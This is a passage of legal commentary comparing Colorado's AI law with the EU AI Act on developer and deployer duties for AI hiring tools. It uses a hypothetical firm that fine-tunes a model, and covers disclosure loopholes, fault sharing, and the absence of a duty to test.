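Colorado's law fills one of the gaps in the AI Act by counting companies that make components for decision tools as developers. Fennick fine-tuned its weights for hiring, so it could be a developer without crossing any compute threshold. Its duties are less clear, because the duty to provide documents refers to a tool "developed by the developer" and, read literally, a company that made only a component has not developed the tool. The model's original developer would probably have no role, because it made a general model and does not know that Fennick used it for hiring.

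The last row shows a different way to handle combined roles. Under Recital 83, a firm with several roles has the duties of each, while Colorado does not treat a firm as a developer if it keeps a tool for internal use, including use by affiliates. Colorado's approach is mostly sensible, because the developer's documents are meant for deployers and the firm would be writing to itself.

But it could give a firm that builds its own tool an argument for withholding information from rejected applicants. An applicant can ask for details such as the tool's version and the kinds of personal data it used, but the deployer has to provide these only as far as it has received the necessary information from the developer. A firm that built its own tool could argue that it has no developer and so received nothing, although it knows more about the tool than any customer would. A court might well reject this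 argument, and the attorney general could address it in the final rules.

Colorado law also draws on the idea of dividing responsibility by contribution. In a discrimination case, the court must decide each developer's and deployer's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that make one of them cover the other's liability for its own discrimination are generally void, which protects small customers from suppliers that try to pass on all the risk. When one firm is both developer and deployer, it has no one to share the fault with.

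The law's main weakness is that developers must disclose what they know but have no general duty to find out more. If Fennick never tests its tool on applicants over fifty, it has no known limitation to report. A recruiter could then receive complete documents and still not learn about the most important fault. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are stricter here because they require Fennick to look for the risks before it sells the tool.
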